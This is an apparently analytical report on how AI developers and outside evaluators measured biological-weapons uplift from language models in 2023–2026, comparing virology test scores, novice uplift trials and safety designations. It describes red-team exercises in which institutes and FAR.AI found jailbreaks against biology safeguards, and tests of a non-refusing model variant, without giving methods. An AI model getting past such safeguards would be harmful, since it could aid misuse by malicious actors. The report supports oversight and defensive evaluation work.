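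In a small laboratory pilot in 2024, Anthropic found that all participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people supposed. So small a pilot is weak evidence, but it weighs against the reason OpenAI gave publicly that year for thinking novices could not use its models to cause harm.

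Anthropic similarly reported in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, that the model was below the company's threshold, and it wrote in a post on 19 March that the threshold was getting closer.

OpenAI's clearest forecast came on 18 June 2025, when it wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High. The post contained no test results. OpenAI thought that detailed laboratory troubleshooting, the kind of help that the virology test measures, was risky in the wrong hands, and it intended to give the general public only high-level answers to such questions. It was also investing in laboratory trials to see how novices performed on harmless substitute tasks, but had decided not to wait for the results before adding safeguards.

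### The combined dates

The table lists the developers' statements alongside the outside findings and the 2025 designations. In the second column, "by" means the tests were finished by that date but no start or end date is public.

| Warning or finding | Measured | Developer informed | Published | Designation of the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, red-teaming of its model | First half of 2023 | Own test | 26 July 2023 | None |
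| OpenAI, GPT-4 trial | By January 2024 | Own test | 31 January 2024 | None |
| UK AISI, five unnamed models | By May 2024 | By 20 May 2024 | 20 May 2024 | None |
| UK AISI, written troubleshooting | Probably mid-2024 | Not disclosed | 18 December 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, o1-preview | By September 2024 | Own test | 12 September 2024 | None (rated Medium) |
| US AISI and UK AISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | By October 2024 | By 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024, without UK AISI's biology results | None |
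| OpenAI, o1, including SecureBio's questions | By December 2024 | Own test | 5 December 2024 | None (rated Medium) |
| US AISI and UK AISI, o1 | By December 2024 | By 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024, without UK AISI's biology results | None (rated Medium) |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including SecureBio's test | By February 2025 | Own test | 24 February 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, deep research, "on the cusp" | By February 2025 | Own test | 25 February 2025 | None (rated Medium) |
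| SecureBio and partners, VCT paper | Not disclosed | Months before publication | Late April 2025 | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | By May 2025 | Own test | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| OpenAI, forecast about upcoming models | No test reported | Not applicable | 18 June 2025 | Not applicable |
| OpenAI and SecureBio staff, ChatGPT agent | By July 2025 | Before release | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
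| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | By August 2025 | Own test | 1 August 2025 | Alert only |

UK AISI published its first results 12 months before Anthropic's first biology designation and just under 14 months before OpenAI's. The VCT paper came out one month before Anthropic's designation and just under three months before OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that ChatGPT agent was the first model it treated as High in biology.

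The developers' own statements are spread over a longer period. Anthropic published its forecast 22 months before it designated Claude Opus 4. OpenAI published the GPT-4 trial more than 17 months before making its own designation, the first Medium rating for biology ten months before, and the "on the cusp" statement just under five months before.

Every outside finding from 2024 in the table concerns a model that its developer never designated. Both the critics and the companies can cite this in their favor.

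### Where the order is clear

UK AISI, an outside evaluator, published the first scored comparison of several companies' models with human experts on 20 May 2024. OpenAI published its comparison of o1-preview with experts sixteen weeks later, and it covered only OpenAI's models. Anthropic had mentioned expert-level answers in 2023 but did not say how often its model gave them or which experts it had matched.

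Developers warned the public of the coming danger almost ten months before outsiders did. Only developers could say that their next models would probably cross a threshold, because outsiders see a new model late in its development, if at all. OpenAI said this about its own models in February 2025, before the VCT paper was public, and again in June.

On uplift, neither developers nor outside researchers were clearly first. OpenAI and RAND both published trials in January 2024, and neither trial produced a warning. OpenAI's trial was larger and came closer to a warning, since it found small gains and OpenAI called for urgent further work.

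The developers' early results also depended on outsiders. Biosecurity experts did much of Anthropic's probing in 2023. Gryphon Scientific wrote OpenAI's tasks and helped write its later questions, and SecureBio supplied the virology set. Almost every entry in the table counts as an outside warning if outsiders only need to have helped produce it. If they must also have been free to publish it themselves, only UK AISI's posts and reports, the joint tests and the VCT paper count.

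### Where private results hide the order

The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI or the American and British institutes tested o1's biology capability first, because neither side has published the dates of its biology tests. OpenAI tested a nearly final version of the model, and the institutes tested a version of it before the December release. OpenAI (2024) mentioned the institutes' tests in the web edition of the card but noted that they were "not included in this report". UK AISI also withheld its biology results.

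It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew by 5 December 2024 that its models had outscored virologists on the virology questions. It knew by then that GPT-4o had scored 41% and o1 59%, but it may not have had the virologists' average of 40%. SecureBio might have told OpenAI earlier that its models had scored higher, or OpenAI might have worked this out when it ran the questions. Chow's report that the researchers sent their results to companies "months" before April 2025 is consistent with both possibilities.

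UK AISI's troubleshooting result, probably from mid-2024, is even harder to place in the sequence. By September, GPT-4o had scored above what turned out to be the expert median on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, so the two organisations may have found much the same thing within weeks of each other. But OpenAI could not have recognised its result as expert-level until it had an expert score, which it published only in December. If the unnamed model UK AISI tested was GPT-4o and OpenAI heard about the result that summer, UK AISI was first. Otherwise the two results may be independent.

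Anthropic's 2023 briefings make it less clear that the outside findings came first. The company gave governments the details of its findings but did not say which governments. Some of the officials who later commissioned tests may already have heard from Anthropic what to look for. In that case, the institute's May 2024 results would partly be a follow-up to Anthropic's private warning.

### Forecasts and measurements

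A defender of the outside evaluators could reply that Anthropic's 2023 post does not diminish UK AISI's 2024 post, because the first was a forecast and the second a measurement. Nobody can check a forecast about a future model at the time it is made, and the forecast does not oblige the company to change anything about the product it is selling. Another group can repeat a measurement of a model that people can already use.

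This objection is strong against the 2023 post, which gave a time range and no scores. It is weaker against OpenAI's February 2025 statement, because the same system card reported results from several biology tests. Treating the outside findings as warnings about harm also required a forecast that good answers would lead to successful laboratory work.

A forecast gives a company time to build safeguards before a model is finished, whereas a measurement on a released model can only help protect later ones. But forecasts mostly help the company that makes them. An official or rival researcher who read in February 2025 that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" could not examine those models or tell how much time was left.

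It is also hard to judge whether the companies' forecasts came true, because the companies decide when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic made its designation within the two to three years it had forecast in 2023, but the forecast was about a real increase in danger, and the Active Site trial did not settle whether one had happened.

OpenAI's forecast of 18 June 2025 may have described test results the company already had. ChatGPT agent came out within a month, after a full set of tests, so OpenAI was probably already testing that model, or a closely related one, when it published the forecast. The forecast's place in the table therefore depends on a test date that OpenAI has not published.

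## How developers used outside results in their 2025 decisions

The major developers had SecureBio's virology results months before the public did, which gave them time to react by April 2025. Chow collected responses for TIME but tied only one directly to the results, xAI's pledge to add virology safeguards to later versions of Grok. OpenAI told him that new protections on o3 and o4-mini had blocked 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations in a thousand hours of adversarial testing.

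Hendrycks told Chow that it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. He did not want the models withdrawn and, like SecureBio, wanted developers to keep full access for trusted researchers. By late October, when the six months were up, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put stronger biology safeguards on at least one new model. Most of what the companies wrote at the time suggests that they were carrying out plans they already had, though they could also have been responding to the warning. An outside result triggered a decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. Otherwise, it supported a decision already made, or the company recorded it and changed nothing.

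### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic mostly uses its safety tests to rule out danger. It picks tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, sets a score in advance, and treats a lower result as evidence that the model is under the threshold. Tests to show that a model has crossed the threshold are harder and more expensive because they usually involve people working with the model.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported seven biology tests for its CBRN-3 threshold, and outsiders had built, graded or run at least part of each one. Anthropic gave both models the same tests and released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 standard, so comparing their results shows which tests could have led it to treat Opus 4 differently.

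| Test | Outside contribution | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Deloitte graded the plans | Uplift of 5 times or more; 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Expert probing | Deloitte staff questioned the models for three days | No fixed level | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to matter |
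| Long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop them | Under 50% rules danger out; over 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% on two tasks | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and partners wrote it | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Deloitte wrote them | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four LAB-Bench question sets | FutureHouse, a research non-profit, wrote them | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level on three |
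| Evading a safety screen | SecureBio wrote it | Full success in at least one case | None | None |

The virology test cannot have made the difference, because both models passed the level of concern, as had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had placed below its threshold in February. Anthropic used the 22.1% figure from SecureBio's paper but set the test result aside because it considered the test saturated. The test was saturated only in a loose sense, since scores were far below 100% and it could still rank models. But once every new model passed, it could no longer rule any of them out.

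The knowledge questions did not distinguish between the two models either. Both beat the experts on 17, one fewer than two older Claude models did, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three sets but fell well short on reading figures, so its result stayed below the level of concern.

The planning trial did separate them, though Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the upper limit for acceptable risk. Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. This was sensible given the size of the trial. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the group with only the internet averaged 25%. If that average had been 22.5%, Opus 4's 63% would have been exactly 2.8 times as high.

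The upper line, a fivefold improvement, was less useful. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic's alternative level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore clear a model, but it could not show that a model had crossed the threshold.

The long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with outsiders, gave the clearest evidence. Each task had several linked steps, and the model was allowed five attempts. Opus 4 scored above the 80% line on one task and between the lower line and the 80% line on the other, and both results were substantially better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Most of the improvement came from the design part of the tasks and little from the laboratory instructions, so Opus 4 had improved mainly in a skill that the virology test does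 not measure.

Sonnet 4's two results on these tasks fell between the lower and upper lines, where Anthropic's rules call for further evaluation. Anthropic pointed out that the model remained below the upper line, but the lower line is the one that matters under a policy that requires proof of safety. Its case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 therefore depended on the planning trial and Deloitte's judgement. Anthropic ran that trial on an earlier and probably weaker version of the model, although it did not expect further testing to change the outcome.

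Deloitte's specialists reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some areas, but that both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), issued with Opus 4, Anthropic added that some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had examined before. To explain the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic cited the long virology tasks, the expert probing and better use of tools, but not the virology test.

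In the same report, Anthropic said that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put its next most advanced model, which became Opus 4, behind stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice in running them. Anthropic also noted that its policy lets it apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it.

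By this account, Opus 4 would have launched with the new protections whatever Deloitte or SecureBio found, so outside results supported the decision but did not trigger it. The support still mattered because, if every test had found nothing concerning, Anthropic could have said the protections were optional and dropped them soon afterwards. The virology score had no visible effect in May.

The virology test may have influenced Anthropic's earlier decision, made after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic has explained that decision by pointing to improvement on weapons-related tests and to the pace of progress. Claude's gains on the virology test were among its most visible, and Anthropic publicised them in March. It is reasonable to infer that the score contributed to the decision, but Anthropic has not named the tests it had in mind.

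It is harder to tell how Anthropic used the government institutes' work. The system card credited the British and American institutes with analysis of chemical risks but reported no biology finding from either. Anthropic shares its complete assessment, including results it withholds from the public, with the bodies that test its models before release.

### Why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High and not o3

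OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, a week before SecureBio's paper showed that it outscored 94% of virologists. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence internally, had decided that o3 did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI (2025) repeated two earlier judgements that are in tension: that the help its models gave experts was a limited risk, and that the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product in the same family as o3, as High.

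| Evidence | o3, April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's 350 virology questions (average human 40%) | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| Open questions on faulty protocols (median expert 42%) | 43% in the best version | Highest of the models compared, but below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge questions (80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80%) | Between the two | Between the two |
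| Probing by outside biologists | None reported | Eight SecureBio staff and seven invited experts |
| Government institutes | Biology tests before release, with no results reported | Tests of the safeguards |
| Decision | Below High | High, as a precaution |

The written tests do not explain the change. ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors on SecureBio's questions. On the protocol questions, it appeared to do slightly worse against the experts than o3 had in April, because OpenAI had since done more to stop models from finding answers online. The same correction lowered o3's score from 43%.

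If OpenAI relied on the protocol questions when it left o3 below High, its evidence was weak. They were the only test on which most versions of o3 trailed the median expert. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg noted that the original questions contain artificial errors inserted into published protocols. It is unclear how closely these resemble real mistakes, and a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered the virology test more informative, and o3 ranked first on it. OpenAI has not said how it weighed the two tests.

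OpenAI did give a reason for its July decision. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of the threshold, and although each recent gain looked minor alone, it believed that several together could take a model over it. This is a good reason not to wait for a dramatic result, and it explains why some model had to be the first. It does not explain why that model was ChatGPT agent, since OpenAI had also described o3 and, before it, deep research as on the cusp.

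SecureBio supplied the most specific new evidence. Its staff tested a version of the agent that did not refuse requests and found that it outperformed o3 on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, but performed at about o3's level on other tasks. They judged that this improvement gave the agent some qualitatively new abilities that would be useful to a malicious person.

The virology test again showed no progress. SecureBio chose 15 questions that o3 usually failed and 10 that it always answered correctly, and the agent repeated o3's pattern. The agent did better than o3 on a different SecureBio test, which highly experienced biologists wrote to capture knowledge that few scientists have. On ten of that test's questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

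That comparison favours the agent somewhat. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, so almost any other capable model would have seemed to do better on them. The gap is also small in absolute terms because there were only ten questions. The agent did worse than o3 on two other SecureBio tests, but the product appeared to change during the testing and began giving quick answers where it had previously searched at length. Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that its references were more accurate than those of earlier models and that it could handle a complicated, multi-part request in a single exchange.

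The seven experts OpenAI invited each spent three to five hours with the model. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 and found its answers close to a specialist's. They saw the largest gains for graduate students and researchers moving between fields, who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could waste months of a partly trained person's work and thousands of dollars. OpenAI's threshold is about novices with basic relevant training, so the experts saw the greatest uplift for people slightly more skilled than the group it describes.

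OpenAI also tested contractors who had trained in other sciences and had no biology background. They took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and similar resources and one with those resources plus ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none. The participants used a pre-release version of the public product, and OpenAI reported the exercise as a check on its safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

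SecureBio's findings at least supported the designation, because they described a new ability where OpenAI's own tests mostly showed none, and OpenAI published that description as part of its assessment. The evidence does not prove that the agent was over the threshold, and OpenAI did not claim that it was. OpenAI has not disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group thought before it saw SecureBio's findings, so it is unclear whether they triggered the designation.

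Better searching is also an incomplete explanation, because o3 could already browse the web and deep research, rated Medium, had been carrying out long searches since February. The agent went further than either, but only in degree.

The state of OpenAI's safeguards may explain more. Because o3 was below High, OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, the formal case that its protections are good enough for release. It put protections on o3 anyway, so a High rating in April would mainly have required it to show before launch that they worked. In June, OpenAI wrote that it had used lessons from these early deployments to significantly improve its systems and fix problems in its human review. By July, its monitors covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and it had a Safeguards Report ready.

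OpenAI may have waited until its safeguards were ready before rating a model High, but that is an inference, and the company has never said so. It may simply have expected to reach the threshold around the middle of the year and prepared for it. In either case, o3's virology result did not change the model's rating. OpenAI had known since at least December 2024 how its models scored on SecureBio's questions, and it recorded the results in successive system cards.

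### Outside tests of the safeguards

Outside findings had a much more visible effect on the protections. OpenAI asked the British and American institutes to try to bypass early versions of its safeguards, using biology queries that OpenAI supplied. UK AISI also saw material that an ordinary attacker would not have, including the policy text and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that reliably defeat the safeguards across many different requests, and OpenAI patched them all. The work had begun on o3 and an earlier set of protections, so the institute was helping OpenAI prepare for a High model before OpenAI had declared one.

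FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the protections relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and could fail together if that monitoring failed. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biology jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk levels. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

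Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack its new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reported that this and other testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had found remedies.

In these cases, the public record shows the situation before the outside finding, the finding itself and the change that followed. It shows no comparable sequence for any capability rating. A jailbreak is easier to act on because the company can reproduce it and knows when it has fixed it, and the fix seldom takes more than some engineering time. A virology score has no agreed remedy, and taking it seriously could delay a product.

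### Google DeepMind's alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published the additional safety information a spokesperson had called "forthcoming" a week earlier. The spokesperson mentioned internal evaluations before release but gave no results. In SecureBio's paper, published about two weeks after Fortune's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the average virologist.

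Google DeepMind announced its alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Google reviewed the model under its safety framework because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. If so, the review started with a comparison between Google's own models, and Google has not said that an outside result prompted it. Google had, however, run an early version of the virology test on Gemini, so some of its test questions came from outside the company.

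Less is public about who else examined the models. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted database of what developers disclose about their agents, records that Google uses outside people to probe the Gemini app but does not name them. On the public evidence, Google recorded the outside virology result and raised its alert based on its own framework. Like OpenAI, it took a precautionary step with a model that could search or reason for longer, after releasing a related model that had already outscored most virologists.

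### xAI's 15%

xAI is the one company that a source describes as acting because of the virology results. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), where the initials stand for Risk Management Framework, has the date 20 February 2025. It includes a table of tests with the Virology Capabilities Test at the top. The table gives the experts' average as 22.1% and the best language model's score, as of January 2025, as 35.4%. xAI thus printed the comparison four days before Anthropic's first disclosure and two months before SecureBio's paper. The date also helps to settle when the researchers told the companies, since xAI must have had the results by 20 February.

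The threshold column reads "X% (e.g. 15%)". This makes more sense as a ceiling for the released product than as a level of concern about ability. A score of 15% was below the experts' score and less than half of what the best model had already achieved, so as a level of concern it would have caught every leading model. xAI wrote that it would build adequate safeguards into Grok, and a model that refuses most practical virology questions would score low however much it knew. On this reading, xAI was using the test to check its safeguards, while Anthropic used it to check ability. However, the 15% was only an example, and xAI left the choice of tests and thresholds to a later version of the policy.

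xAI did not follow the spirit of the draft when it released its next flagship model, Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July, the day OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, as it had with earlier versions. xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed.

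On 20 August, xAI (2025) updated its risk framework, which covers misuse and loss of control and sets out thresholds and measures that the company "may utilize". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has the same date, presents the company's safety work as following that framework. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a policy of declining requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, with particular emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Adding that policy to the model's standing instructions greatly reduced its answers to harmful queries. Relying on intent is a weakness in virology, because an attacker's troubleshooting question can look exactly like a graduate student's.

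xAI's position later moved further from a 15% ceiling. In an announcement linked to Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, SpaceXAI, as the company was by then calling itself, argued that refusing routine biological work hampers outbreak detection and research. It considered this risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A model that scored under 15% on the virology test because it refused would be doing exactly what the company now warned against.

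If Chow's account is right, the outside result led xAI to write a passage in a draft policy. There is no sign that it delayed a model or led to a designation.

### Meta and the makers of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025. Anyone can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall it. Early warnings therefore ought to matter more for these developers, who have to act on them before release.

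There is little evidence that developers used outside results in their 2025 decisions. Chow reported no reply from Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety policies by late 2025. The list includes Meta and xAI but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese companies that publish strong open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and found a trial only at Anthropic. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 trial of 2024, so an entry of "None" does not mean that a company had never run one.

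No public decision by Meta or the open-weight developers in 2025 shows any influence from the outside biology results. This doesn't mean that these developers ignored the results. By Chow's account, the researchers sent their findings to the "major" companies, which may not have included all of these developers. A company could also have tested its models privately and found them weaker.

The gap limited what the designations could achieve. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that not every organisation would take the same precautions, and that biological capability might soon be widely accessible. By 2026, open-weight models from Zhipu and Reflection scored more than 50% on the text questions of the revised virology test. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had told Chow in April 2025 that the most conscientious companies were spending time and money on this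 work while others did not have to. He wanted the law to require an evaluation before any new version of a model is released.

### The case against letting one test decide

Anthropic and OpenAI would both argue that a virology score should not have triggered anything by itself. Their system cards contain good evidence for this, because several tests went wrong in ways that a fixed rule would not have caught. OpenAI's April figure for o3 on the protocol questions fell once the company removed answers that the model could find online. Some computational tasks that the firm Faculty built for Anthropic were meant to measure reasoning but rewarded models for recalling published results.

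Claude Opus 4's score on SecureBio's test of creative biology, which Anthropic used for its next threshold up, depended heavily on the scoring rule. The model averaged 45%, but its score rose to 81% when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a person without expertise could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. SecureBio's researchers thought experts would score about 10%, but nobody had yet measured this, so Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence.

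Single-test rules would have changed when Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections, and to which models. Chow reported that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 26.9% on the virology test. If outscoring the experts on that test had been enough to require the protections, that model would have needed them eleven months before Anthropic first applied them to any model. Sonnet 4 would have needed them too. Opus 4 would not have needed them under a rule based on LAB-Bench, because it read figures badly, or under a strict rule based on the planning trial. Laboratory results would be a better basis than any of these, but Anthropic was still funding that research and was unsure how uplift on its tests translated into the real world.

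However, this flexibility meant that scores companies set in advance, which are supposed to bind them when a result is inconvenient, did not bind any company in 2025. Anthropic's virology test result passed a level of concern without consequence, yet the company treated a planning trial result on the safe side of another level as grounds for caution. OpenAI published human baselines for three of its four biology tests of o3 but did not say what combination of results would count as High. Even with every published score, a reader could not have predicted either company's decision. Anthropic's judgement leaned towards caution with Opus 4, while Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI's leaned the other way with o3.

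The developers could keep their judgement and still give outside results a defined role by stating beforehand which findings would oblige them to test further or explain in writing why a model remained below the threshold. Anthropic came close to this with the long virology tasks, where a score between 50% and 80% calls for more evaluation. Under such a rule for the virology test, OpenAI could still have rated o3 below High in April 2025, but it would have had to explain why a model that outscored 94% of virologists could not yet meaningfully help a novice.

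## Whether expert-level test scores show a real danger

OpenAI could have offered such an explanation, because a model that outscores virologists does not necessarily enable a novice to do a virologist's work. The model has to answer well, and the novice has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, and carry out the advice by hand. The novice must also overcome obstacles that advice cannot remove, such as getting restricted materials or finding somewhere to work unnoticed. Because the developers' thresholds concern uplift, the novice must do better than they would have done with the internet alone.

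| Claim | Kind of study that tests it | What the study leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers well | Question tests with no human user, such as the VCT | Whether a novice would get the same answers |
| A novice can draw the answer out | Trials in which people answer questions or write plans, with and without a model | Whether the written answer would work in practice |
| The novice can act on the answer | Laboratory trials with novices | Getting materials and premises, and everything after the laboratory |
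| The remaining obstacles do not stop the novice | No public study tests this directly | How much a model would help |

A laboratory trial also depends on the first two claims, since a model can help participants only if its answers are right and they manage to get them. If novices with a model do no better than novices without one, the result alone does not show whether the model's answers were wrong, the novices failed to get the right ones, or they could not use them in the lab.

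### Why a low score says more than a high one

Ho and Berg published their review on 13 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. They counted the biology tests in the model documents of eight developers. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, including at least one for its next threshold up. OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no detail. Ho and Berg found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek showing whether those companies had run such tests.

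About 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's used fixed questions that a computer can mark. Three of Anthropic's ten tests involved people, either volunteers working with the model or specialists probing it. Much of the published evidence therefore showed whether a model answers well, but little about what anyone could do with the answers. Only Anthropic stated what result on a particular test would cause concern.

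Ho and Berg found low scores more informative than high ones because a model that cannot answer the questions cannot give a novice useful help. Suppose, for example, that an assessor initially sees a 20% chance that a model would give novices serious help, and that 95% of the helpful models and 60% of the harmless ones would pass the test. A pass raises the assessor's estimate only to 28%, while a fail lowers it to 3%. If more harmless models passed, a pass would raise the estimate even less.

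A low score is also less reassuring if the company tested the model poorly. The near-zero GPT-4o result that Righetti questioned, for example, may have understated what people could do with the model.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in its precaution. These judgements are consistent because Anthropic's policy depends on whether the company can rule the danger out, and the test results no longer allowed it to. Ho and Berg gave some weight to the virology test, because a model that beats experts on hard questions about practical know-how could more plausibly help amateurs. They accepted sceptics' objections that written tests do not measure physical skill and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory. But they thought sceptics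 might overrate the importance of physical skill, and they noted that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

High scores on question tests do not settle whether a model is dangerous, so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence, including its planning trial, to clear Claude Sonnet 4. Ho and Berg noted that outsiders had to take such evidence largely on trust because Anthropic had not published the trial's marking scheme.

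### Plans and answers on paper

In January 2024, RAND (2024) published the results of an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams each had the internet and one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

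*The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared attack plans written with and without a model. Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average and those written without one scored 3.52, a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to support an effective attack. The paper concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the operational risk".

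The exercise found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out an effect. RAND's statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect could have been between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to about 4.3, which still means a plan with multiple flaws on RAND's scale.

RAND also found that a team's make-up probably mattered much more than access to a model. It ran three extra teams, all with models. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (Lizka, 2024), the two with no biology experience and little AI experience came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third, made up of skilled AI users without a background in biology, came first. RAND attributed this to careful reading of the scientific literature. The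 team's score was probably too high, because its plan skipped the experts' final discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

RAND's study used models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards on. One model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to web searches. The result is therefore evidence about how much early chatbots would help mixed teams, most of which included someone with biology experience. It is weak evidence about how much a 2025 model would help a novice.

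Later trials of written tasks found large gains. AISI reported that novices who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with novices who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have done so, with a range of 41% to 66% across the interval. Even 41% would be a substantial gain.

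In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using only the internet and using it with several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the computing tasks, each either with or without models.

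On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, which was above the virologists' average. Novices with models also beat specialists on two of the three other tests that had an expert score. Across all the tasks, models raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline result, that novices became 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is again a ratio of odds.

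The models usually scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the virology test, novices who could consult o3 and several other models scored well below o3's own 43.8%. On two other tests, the novices scored 25.3% and 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 49.2% and 60.5%. Some novices may have trusted the models too little, since those who deferred more to the models did better.

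Two of the eight sets did not fit the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Combining the two may really have helped, but a few participants had found the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. On a long virology task, novices did about as well without models (58.2%) as with them (53.4%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

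The virology result has a narrow base because the same ten people answered all the written questions. Some participants were new to biology but had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. Participants also started from questions that experts had written, whereas a novice in a laboratory would first have to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which details mattered and put the problem into words. The study therefore tested an easier version of the claim that a novice can get the answer from a model.

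The researchers reported that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Most tasks resembled ordinary research questions, which models had little reason to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about how safeguards would respond to an openly dangerous request.

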